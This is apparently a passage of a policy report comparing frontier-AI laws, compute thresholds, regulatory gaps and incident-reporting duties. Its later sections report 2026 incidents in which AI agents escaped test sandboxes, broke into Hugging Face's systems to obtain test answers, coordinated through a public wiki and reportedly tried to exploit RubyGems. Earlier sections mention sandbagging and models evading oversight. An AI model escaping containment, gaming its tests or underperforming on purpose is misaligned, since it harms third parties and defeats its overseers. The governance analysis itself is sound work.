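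The government has also relied on voluntary promises. At a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. CSIS ranks these commitments among the least demanding of the nine frameworks it compares.

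On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator. This would go well beyond the government's 2024 proposal for a law on the most powerful models. Ministers don't have to act on the committee's recommendations.

### The same cases under three approaches

| Case | South Korea | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 4, available to the public | Safety duties if it meets the other two conditions | Filing and security assessment, if it can influence public opinion | No frontier duties; voluntary testing |
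| Model 4, used only by its developer | Probably no safety duties | Outside the generative AI rules | No frontier duties; voluntary testing |
| Model 1, in a public chatbot | Users must be told that it is AI | Filing and security assessment, if it can influence public opinion | General law, such as data protection |
| Weather system trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, sold to businesses | Safety duties if it meets the other two conditions | Outside the generative AI rules | No frontier duties; voluntary testing |

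Only South Korea's approach could impose safety duties on the weather system, because it covers very large systems even if they generate no text or images and are never released to the public. Only China's requires official clearance for a small chatbot. Such a chatbot could spread false information widely, though it poses little risk of the catastrophes that frontier laws address.

The British institute can examine models that fall below a compute threshold or haven't been released to the public. It could test Model 2 for hacking ability, or examine Model 4 while only the developer's staff were using it, but it would need the developer's agreement in both cases.

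## How well training compute identifies powerful models

The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations are useful only if training compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do. Two papers from 2024 set out most of the arguments for and against that assumption. Developers have since changed their training methods, which makes it possible to check some of the papers' claims.

### The case for compute

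In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend using training compute to identify powerful models, though they don't think it measures danger directly. They start from scaling laws, the observed pattern that more training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. A model with lower loss can usually do more. A more capable model can do more harm, because criminals can use it for more and because people rely on it more and suffer more when it fails.

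Training compute is only loosely linked to a model's abilities and to the harm it could cause. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly while loss falls gradually, and larger models do worse on a few tasks. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well institutions cope. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

They still prefer compute to more accurate measures, for practical reasons. A developer can calculate the compute from its training plan, so a law can require precautions during the run, such as protecting the parameters from theft. Cloud companies can check how much computing a customer used without seeing its data or the model's design. Compute is also hard to cheat on. A company that cuts it to stay below a threshold normally gets a weaker model, but it could design a model to score badly on a benchmark without losing the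 underlying ability.

Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, on a price assumption they call optimistic. At $2 an hour per chip and 40 per cent of peak speed, the cost would be nearer $140 million.

Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should be a first filter. Developers above the threshold would notify the regulator and test their models, and the test results would determine most of the safeguards. Regulators in other fields also use first filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, does a full ecological assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. Heim and Koessler add that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and less final the duty attached to it should be. By that standard,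 using compute alone to prohibit a training run needs much more justification than using it to require a notification.

### Hooker's objections

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, which summarises her essay for policymakers, notes that she was then head of Cohere For AI, the research lab of a company that sells language models.

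Hooker pointed out that no government had explained why it set its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Researchers were also poor at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale, so any choice was partly a guess. Some known harms that grow with size, such as leaking private data from the training set, already occurred in models far below either threshold. She also argued that cleaner data and better training methods were letting small models overtake large ones. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B, which had 22 times as many parameters.

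Those comparisons are weaker than they look because they count parameters, and a small model may have been trained on far more data. Falcon's developers reported training it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula comes to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. It outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, a much smaller gap than the 22-fold difference in parameters.

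She also pointed out in 2024 that the American threshold of 10^26 operations applied to no deployed model. That changed in February 2025, when xAI's Grok-3 exceeded it.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of the thresholds. Both sides agree that compute is a loose measure of risk, but they disagree about whether it is good enough for deciding which models to examine more closely.

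### GPT-5 and the ranking by compute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute, which hadn't happened before in the GPT series.

The explanation is that new reinforcement learning techniques for training models to reason made post-training far more productive. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now cut pre-training to $20 million and get the same performance. The tenfold saving is a rough figure based on limited data, and it varies between benchmarks. OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques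 to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but Epoch thinks it lacked the time, the training data and the compute for experiments.

Epoch doesn't estimate GPT-5's total training compute. If GPT-5 used a tenth of the 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch estimates for GPT-4.5, its total was about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and below the American one. The American definition of a frontier model would then cover GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, which is the better model.

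The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Epoch found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of the best models up to September 2025 were probably below about 6 × 10^25. The EU's presumption would have covered many of them, but California's definition would not. Meanwhile, the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year, but they didn't always produce the best models.

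This may have been temporary. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in pre-training growth to both chip shortages and cheaper ways of improving performance. Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship model to exceed GPT-4.5's compute, because post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1 per cent of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months, after which the total compute budget would have to grow.

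Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to compute, and at most about 14 per cent, in large models. The EU and California both also count later training by the developer, which now looks like the better choice.

### Copying a larger model

Reducing training compute normally makes a model less capable, but a developer can avoid this through distillation, which means training a small "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* gives the example of a student that takes less than 10^25 FLOP to train and is nearly as capable as its teacher.

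Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total would close this gap but create a worse problem. If regulators counted Model 4's 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP towards every model that learned from it, even Model 1, with 3 billion parameters, would exceed the American threshold. The European Commission avoids this by excluding the teacher's training, but that lets highly capable students stay below 10^25 FLOP.

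### Computation at the time of use

A model can also improve after training if its operator lets it reason for longer or generate many answers and pick the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a compute threshold as capable as those above it. But returns from extra inference often level off. For example, a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might not be able to use most of it.

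Counting inference towards the threshold would make a model's legal status depend on how much people use it. Model 2 needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token, so an answer that takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 1.4 × 10^16 operations. After about 260 million such answers, its combined training and inference compute would reach 10^25 FLOP, although the model would be no more dangerous than before.

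*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that adding a second, lower threshold might preserve training compute as a way to identify powerful models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats inference, distillation and fine-tuning as separate ways around a threshold, though a developer can combine all three. It notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of pre-training compute.

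### What outsiders can measure

Regulators can measure training compute fairly easily, because developers know the figure and the law can require them to disclose it. Everyone else has to estimate it. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it can't rule out. It rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. The list leaves out models released since mid-2025, such as Grok 4 and GPT-5, so the true number is probably a good deal higher.

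When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch often estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. In a test on models whose compute Epoch already knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One Llama 3 model was trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as Model 2, but the method gave an estimate of 2 × 10^25, twice the EU threshold. The list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, a sixth of Epoch's other estimate, and the American threshold lies between the two.

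Researchers can't use figures of this kind to check whether compute predicts capability, because the method assumes that it does.

Public information about training compute has become scarcer. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though the model had been released a year earlier. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, one would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either growth slowed or companies stopped revealing enough to show that it continued. Neither Epoch nor any developer appears to have published a training compute estimate for a closed model released in 2026, so nobody outside the companies and their regulators can say with confidence which of those models exceed 10^26 FLOP.

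### The drift of a fixed threshold

Better algorithms and data steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years it takes to fall tenfold is:

t = 1 ÷ log₁₀(r)

| Annual fall in compute needed | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Compute needed after one year to match a 10^26 model | Time until matching Model 3 takes less than 10^25 FLOP |
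|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 15 months |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 9 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 months |

At the fastest of these rates, a developer with Model 2's compute could match a 10^26 model a year after its release and stay below both thresholds.

The threefold rate is the best supported. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The 95 per cent range for the halving time is wide, at 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold fall could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years. The data also end in 2023, before reasoning training. The sixfold and sixteenfold rates are better read as scenarios for faster progress. Epoch's estimate of a tenfold saving from reasoning training suggests that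 such rates are possible for a year or so, but it describes a single jump and doesn't establish a trend.

The rate also depends on what researchers measure. Heim and Koessler found only a few studies of algorithmic efficiency and no agreement on which performance measure to use. A single number for all abilities is convenient, but models' hacking and biology skills may well improve at different speeds.

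Lowering the threshold at the rate of algorithmic progress would keep it at a constant level of capability, but the danger posed by that capability can change. If software companies repair the flaws that a model can find, the same hacking ability does less harm. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the pace of algorithmic progress as the upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. Some proposed compute caps fall over time.

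A fixed threshold also falls behind the largest models. If the compute used in the biggest training runs grows fivefold a year, a threshold that matches them today will be a tenth of the biggest run in about 1.4 years. It will then cover a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier. Regulators thus face pressure both to raise the threshold and to lower it, because the same progress that makes small models more dangerous also lets more companies train large ones.

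### Forecasts of how many models will qualify

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 released models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the range is 45 to 148 and the median is 81. When they wrote the paper, in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded the lower threshold and two exceeded the higher one.

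They first projected the total compute for AI worldwide, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This figure is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, and they admit the weights are subjective. They then assumed that 40 per cent of the total would go to training released models, falling to 30 per cent from 2027, and divided that share among large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017–2023.

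Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and got a similar answer. It forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its cautious and aggressive scenarios ranged from 10 to 80 for 2027 and from 61 to 528 for 2030. The two forecasts could share the same errors, because both draw on Epoch's database and extrapolate trends from before reasoning training changed how developers spend compute. The start of 2027 is only weeks away, but there are too few public estimates for 2026 to check the forecast properly.

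Neither forecast directly gives the number of models a regulator would supervise. They omit models that companies never reveal, and Epoch counts a base model and its later versions as one. Some of the models they count will also be sold only in countries where the law doesn't apply.

A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the workload steadier. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Hooker also recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures of risk.

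If the threshold depended on competitors' compute, a model could leave the category because a rival had trained a bigger one, even though the first model was as dangerous as before. Developers would also struggle to know in advance whether they were covered, because they can calculate their own compute before a run but not their competitors'. The regulator would therefore have to publish a figure based on confidential reports.

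### Two kinds of error

A compute threshold can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones, such as specialised biology tools. Heim and Koessler report that these tools typically use about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models, and that their abilities depend more on the quality of their data. President Biden's 2023 order set a lower threshold for biological models, but none of the current frontier laws in the EU or the US states has one.

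Open models make this error more serious. Epoch AI found that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year, including in models that run on a personal computer. If a frontier model can help an amateur attack a hospital's network, a much smaller model may soon be able to do the same, and its developer may have no frontier duties.

The second error would occur if a company repeated GPT-4's training run today. The run would use about twice as much compute as the EU threshold, so the law would presume that the model posed systemic risk, even though many cheaper models now surpass it.

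EU law provides remedies when the compute threshold misclassifies a model. The provider of a model above the threshold can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below it. California's law has neither remedy, and its revenue test does not bring in dangerous models trained with less than 10^26 operations.

### Testing what the model can do

Capability tests are the obvious alternative to training compute, and the United States has moved some way towards them. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws without human help. According to CSIS, this prompted the White House to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. This led to the voluntary cyber test in June's executive order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models,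 has agreements with five large developers to test their models before release.

The strongest objection to classifying models by capability tests is that the results come too late and may be wrong. Before training, a regulator would have to rely on forecasts of specific abilities, which are unreliable. A test can show that a model is able to do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way. Companies can choose favourable tests, and a model can deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Regulators also need far more expertise and access to check a capability result than a count of operations.

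Some companies use a measure called effective compute, which adjusts training compute for algorithmic progress. If older methods would have needed four times as much compute to match a model's performance, the model's effective compute is four times its actual training compute. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now. The measure depends on the benchmark chosen, and a company that published it would reveal how good its algorithms were.

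### Counting users

Some harms grow with the number of people a model reaches, whatever its training compute. A biased hiring model used by ten thousand employers does more damage than a more capable one used by ten. EU law already takes reach into account. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, and the AI Act lists reach among the criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk.

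But a regulator can't count users before release, and a model used only by its developer's staff has hardly any. If Model 4 escaped its developer's control during internal use, a test based on reach would not have covered it before then. Reach is therefore a poor test for the catastrophic risks that frontier laws address, though it is a sensible extra test for widely used products.

### Attaching the rules to the developer

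A law could instead cover everything built by companies that spend heavily on AI. Such a company couldn't avoid the law by training a smaller model more efficiently. GPT-5 would be covered because OpenAI made it, whether training took 4 × 10^25 or 4 × 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs, so a rule based on total spending would also count the research behind a model.

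Outsiders can also monitor a developer's computing capacity more easily than its individual models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the computing capacity of five leading developers, but nobody has published comparable figures for their latest models.

The FRONTIER Act grades developers by revenue and spending but still requires them to have a model above 10^26 operations. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, supports the bill but would change both criteria. He would class a developer as very large if it met either the revenue or the spending test, so that a laboratory with very high spending and no revenue would qualify. He would also let officials lower the compute threshold as well as raise it, and let a model qualify through high scores on official benchmarks.

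The main weakness of a developer test is that a company can produce a dangerous model without spending much. A small company could distil a leading model, or download an open one and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Spending thresholds also become outdated as training gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, or rises 1.4-fold a year. If the compute needed for a given capability also falls threefold a year, the cost of training a model with that capability falls about 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold in roughly 1.6 years. A test of a company's total spending is less sensitive to this than a test of the cost of one model, because leading companies tend to spend their savings on further research. It would still miss a newcomer that reaches a dangerous capability cheaply.

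### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler respond to these problems by arguing that compute only has to select models for a closer look. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also favours compute thresholds, while conceding that they aren't perfect. Heim and Koessler's argument works well against complaints about harmless models above the threshold. If the first duty is just to notify the regulator, the developer of a harmless model only has to do some paperwork, and testing can then release the model from any heavier duties.

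Using training compute as a first filter doesn't resolve the objection that dangerous models can fall below the threshold. The later tests examine only the models that the filter selects, so however good they are, they can't find the ones it missed. Lowering the threshold helps for a while, but it brings in many harmless models, and dangerous models made by distillation may still fall below it.

A law therefore needs a way to cover a model regardless of its compute, such as the European Commission's power of designation or King's benchmark test. Someone also has to look for such models, which takes staff, computing power and up-to-date tests. The June draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI until the 2029 fiscal year. King thinks Congress should still invest heavily in the centre's technical capacity, even if other officials handle licensing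 and enforcement.

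## What the legal categories leave out

Even a perfectly set compute threshold would leave some powerful models and dangerous activities outside the law. Legislators left some of these gaps deliberately, for instance to spare small companies. They seem to have overlooked others because they assumed that a company finishes a model, releases it and only then relies on it.

### Small developers

In California, a start-up that trains Model 4 with investors' money but stays below the revenue threshold only has to publish a transparency report when it releases the model. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* lists the required contents: the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions. Only large developers must add their assessments of catastrophic risk, so the start-up would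 not have to disclose whether Model 4 can help someone build a weapon.

Legislators considered covering more of these developers but decided against it. According to CSIS, a draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to send the legislature a proposal if developers with less money or further behind the frontier might create substantial catastrophic risk. Those developers would have stayed exempt until the legislature passed another law. In New York, legislators removed a tier for distilled models that had cost at least $5 million in compute.

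Exempting small companies from writing a safety framework makes sense when their models are cheap, but renting the chips for Model 4 would cost about $167 million. A company that can pay that much can also afford to write the framework.

### Models released before the law applied

The EU gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before August 2025. Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, the two models with the largest public compute estimates, both came out before the 2025 cutoff. If their developers still offer these models in the EU, they have until the 2027 deadline to meet the safety duties.

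California's SB 53 has no grace period, since anyone who "has trained" a frontier model counts as a frontier developer. But developers must publish a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model. xAI released Grok 4 about six months before the law took effect, so it doesn't have to publish a report on the original version, though it must still report critical safety incidents involving that version.

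Legislators often give existing products extra time to comply. The resulting gap in coverage shrinks as companies retire old models, but it lasts longer for models that people have already downloaded.

### Military and national-security uses

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private contractor supplies them. This exclusion was deliberate, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The exclusion refers to systems, so a general-purpose model also sold to civilian customers stays in its legal category. A developer that built a version of Model 4 solely for a defence ministry would have a much stronger claim to be outside the Act.

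SB 53 has a narrower exclusion. Model 4 remains a frontier model if the US military uses it, but the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced by Counsel Stack, excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". So the developer's framework doesn't have to address a disaster caused by the military's lawful use of the model. A state could hardly regulate the armed forces, so any remedy would have to come from Congress.

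### Published parameters

Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it can't monitor copies on other people's computers or add new safeguards to them. In the EU, it still keeps its safety duties if the model has systemic risk. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model, which would stop new downloads from the developer's own site but leave existing copies in use.

In California, publishing a model's parameters counts as deployment, so the developer must issue a transparency report. The incident rules fit published models poorly. One kind of reportable incident is unauthorised access to parameters that leads to death or injury, but nobody needs authorisation to download public parameters.

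Someone who strips the safeguards from a published copy of Model 4 uses far too little compute to become a frontier developer in California or, under the one-third rule, a provider in the EU.

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and derivatives. CSIS finds that this was one of the bill's most controversial provisions and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes it. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, revived the idea in July with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to maintain ways to suspend or shut down advanced systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Developers could do this for a model on their own servers but not for downloaded copies, so a law aimed at those copies would have to apply before the model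 is published.

### Duties that wait for release

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces several other gaps to ordinary product law, in which a company's duties begin when its product reaches the market. Regulators of some dangerous technologies step in earlier. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before they start testing.

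Apart from the notification duty, most EU duties for general-purpose models begin only when the developer puts the model on the market. California's transparency report isn't due until the developer makes the model available to a third party, and access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. So an outside firm could test Model 4 for months before the public learned anything about it.

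That exception is sensible, because developers would otherwise have a reason to avoid outside testing. The timing is harder to defend when a developer uses a model heavily before releasing it. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can move gradually from experiments into everyday work, so there may be no single moment that a regulator could call deployment.

### Internal use in the EU

Developers can use a model internally long before they release it. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Staff may also use a version with fewer restrictions than the public one. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with any request, and internal systems that can change code or start training runs.

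Pistillo calls it an open question whether the AI Act covers such use. The argument that it does has three steps:

1. Article 2 applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the market. For AI systems, it also applies to putting them into service, which includes supplying them for the company's "own use".
2. Under recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
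3. A model needs tools, permissions and connections to do useful work inside a company, and these make it part of a system.

Kwon and Casper conclude that most models in operational internal use would be covered. That conclusion is probably too broad, because the same recital excludes purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. If Model 4 writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot, its use may well be essential to that product. If it designs experiments for a successor that the company may never sell, the company has a better case for exclusion.

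The company could also cite two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this protects models built to study AI safety, for example, but not models that speed up commercial development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. That exemption doesn't help a company whose internal use already counts as putting the model into service, so the dispute is again about recital 97.

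Even if the Act applies, the AI Office receives less information about an internal model, because the detailed Model Report normally isn't due until the model reaches the market. Before then, the Office mainly has the company's general safety framework and any incident reports. The company might not even notify the Office that Model 4 exists, since it could deny being a provider if it never planned to market the model.

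Part of this gap exists because lawmakers chose to exclude purely internal processes. They may have been thinking of ordinary office tools rather than a model that helps build its own successor.

### Internal use in California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act address internal use directly, but mainly for large developers. A large developer's framework must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must review its assessments before deploying a frontier model or using it "extensively" internally. It must also send the state a confidential summary of its internal-use assessments, normally every quarter.

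Kwon and Casper mainly criticise the two statutes for not defining "extensively". Fifty engineers using Model 4 to write code every day may count as extensive use, and so may a single automated process that runs experiments all night. A company can choose the reading that suits it. This looks like a drafting oversight. New York's financial regulator could probably correct it by rule, but California would need new legislation.

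The states also receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law provides for an independent check. A regulator would struggle to tell whether a short, reassuring summary reflected a safe model or poor testing.

Small developers don't have to send summaries. If the start-up in the earlier example kept Model 4 for its own staff, it wouldn't have to publish a framework or a transparency report. It would have to report only critical safety incidents, and the state might not know the model existed.

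Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information about a model to show that the law covers it, but can't demand that information until they have shown this. New York's register of large developers helps only partly, because it lists companies and not the models they use internally.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal proposal from 2025, has a similar weakness. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and parameters on request, and bar them from deploying a model if they refused. But it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban wouldn't affect a company that kept the model to itself.

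### Small changes that add up

A company can also change a model substantially through many small steps. Suppose it assesses Model 4 in January, trains it a little more on company code each day in February, and then gives it access to servers and lets it start training runs. By March the model may be far more capable and harder to supervise than it was in January.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that changes have materially undermined its safety case. The Code mentions new tools and more inference compute as examples. California lets large developers write their own criteria for when a change to a model is big enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper object that under both rules, a company can judge each change by itself and call every one minor. Comparing the model with the last version the company fully assessed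 would largely solve this.

Changes by several companies are harder to deal with. If three companies in turn each add a fifth of Model 2's original training compute, the total in FLOP is:

6.3 × 10^24 + 3 × 1.26 × 10^24 ≈ 1.01 × 10^25

The final model is just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. None of the three companies has exceeded the one-third limit, so normally none of them becomes the provider of the modified model, and nobody has to notify the Commission. The Commission seems to have accepted this gap for now, though it could still designate the model as posing systemic risk.

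### Agents and systems with several models

An AI agent is a system in which a model plans and carries out a series of actions with little supervision. Its abilities depend on its tools and permissions as well as the model. Kwon and Casper add that several agents working together can behave in ways that none of them would alone.

The EU's Code partly accounts for this by treating new tools as a possible reason to reassess a model. California's definition of catastrophic risk is less flexible because it requires an incident "involving a frontier model". If a hundred agents all running on Model 3 together caused $2 billion in damage, the incident would not involve a frontier model because Model 3 is below the threshold.

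California's legislators probably didn't foresee this problem. One response is the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced in September. According to WLRN, the bill would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. It would cover agents whatever model they run on, but guidelines alone don't oblige developers to do anything.

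### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents that ran on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the test answers (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

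Independent researchers later found that thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had already used a German wiki for software developers as a notice board between 11 May and 2 July, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The researchers counted 14,666 edits. They also reported that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempt to exploit the flaw, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*.

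Duties to report such events are new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. The table applies the current laws and the main federal bill to the Hugging Face incident.

| Law | Was the model covered? | Had a duty begun? | Was a report due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | GPT-5.6 Sol, very probably; the unreleased model is disputed | Yes, in August 2025 | Probably, to the AI Office |
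| California SB 53 | Yes, if it took more than 10^26 operations | Yes, in January 2026 | Arguably not |
| New York RAISE Act | Same compute test, with a link to New York | No, it starts in January 2027 | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Same compute test | No, it is still a bill | Probably, within 72 hours, if it had been law |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Only if it met all three conditions | For a model provided in Korea, yes | Unclear |
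| China's Interim Measures | Only if offered to the public in mainland China | Not for internal tests | No |
| United Kingdom | No frontier category | No | No |

The FRONTIER Act gives a different result from the state laws because its definition of a reportable incident includes loss of control without injury.

### Did OpenAI have to report to the EU?

GPT-5.6 Sol was already public when OpenAI ran the test. If OpenAI offered it in the EU and its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the model was presumed to fall in the systemic-risk category and Article 55 applied. OpenAI hasn't published the compute figure, but a leading model of 2026 very probably exceeded that threshold.

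The unreleased model is harder to classify because Article 2(8) has an exclusion for testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers say the Act therefore doesn't cover the tests. The exclusion doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The agents did reach the real world, but an escape doesn't fit that definition.

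Signatories to the Code of Practice, including OpenAI, have made a separate, voluntary commitment to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle. The Code can't extend the Act to models that the Act doesn't cover.

The incident also had to be "serious". The Hugging Face attack doesn't clearly meet the Act's own definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), though damage to the company's systems might count as serious harm to property. The attack fits much better under serious cybersecurity breaches, a category the AI Office adds.

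*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. An attack involving only unreleased models would be a harder case, because the company could rely on the testing exclusion without having to explain the role of a model already on the market.

When a report is due, the provider sends it to the AI Office and, if appropriate, to national authorities, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident. Officials quoted in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before going public.

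A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that OpenAI didn't file a report on RubyGems. Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. ABC Color quotes a spokesman who was discussing that incident in early September and confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Euractiv wrote later that month that OpenAI hadn't reported the wiki incident. The spokesman may have meant the Hugging Face report, and Euractiv's account is more specific.

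If Euractiv is right, OpenAI appears to treat only the most severe events as serious. That reading of the definition is defensible in the wiki case, where the agents mostly edited public pages. It would be less defensible in the RubyGems case if the researchers' claim of an attempted exploit is correct.

Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that both companies have since handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. One topic is whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape. According to Mondaq, Article 91 lets the Commission demand the information it needs to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. A company that thinks those articles don't cover its tests could therefore also contest the request, and the Court of Justice might have to decide.

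### Did OpenAI have to report to California?

OpenAI easily passes California's revenue test, but outsiders can't confirm that its models exceed the compute threshold. If the models do exceed it, the duty to report incidents had already begun, because it doesn't depend on releasing them.

The difficulty is the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena concentrate on deception, the only one of the definition's four categories that doesn't require actual harm, and apply that category's three conditions to the attack.

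- Deception of the developer: OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions and used stolen answers, but it wasn't publicly known whether they had tried to hide this.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it: this condition is arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks and not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.
- Materially increased catastrophic risk: Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, since the attack hurt nobody and caused limited financial damage.

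They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Any report would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services and needed little more than the date and a short summary. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so it will be just as unclear whether their laws require companies to report similar incidents.

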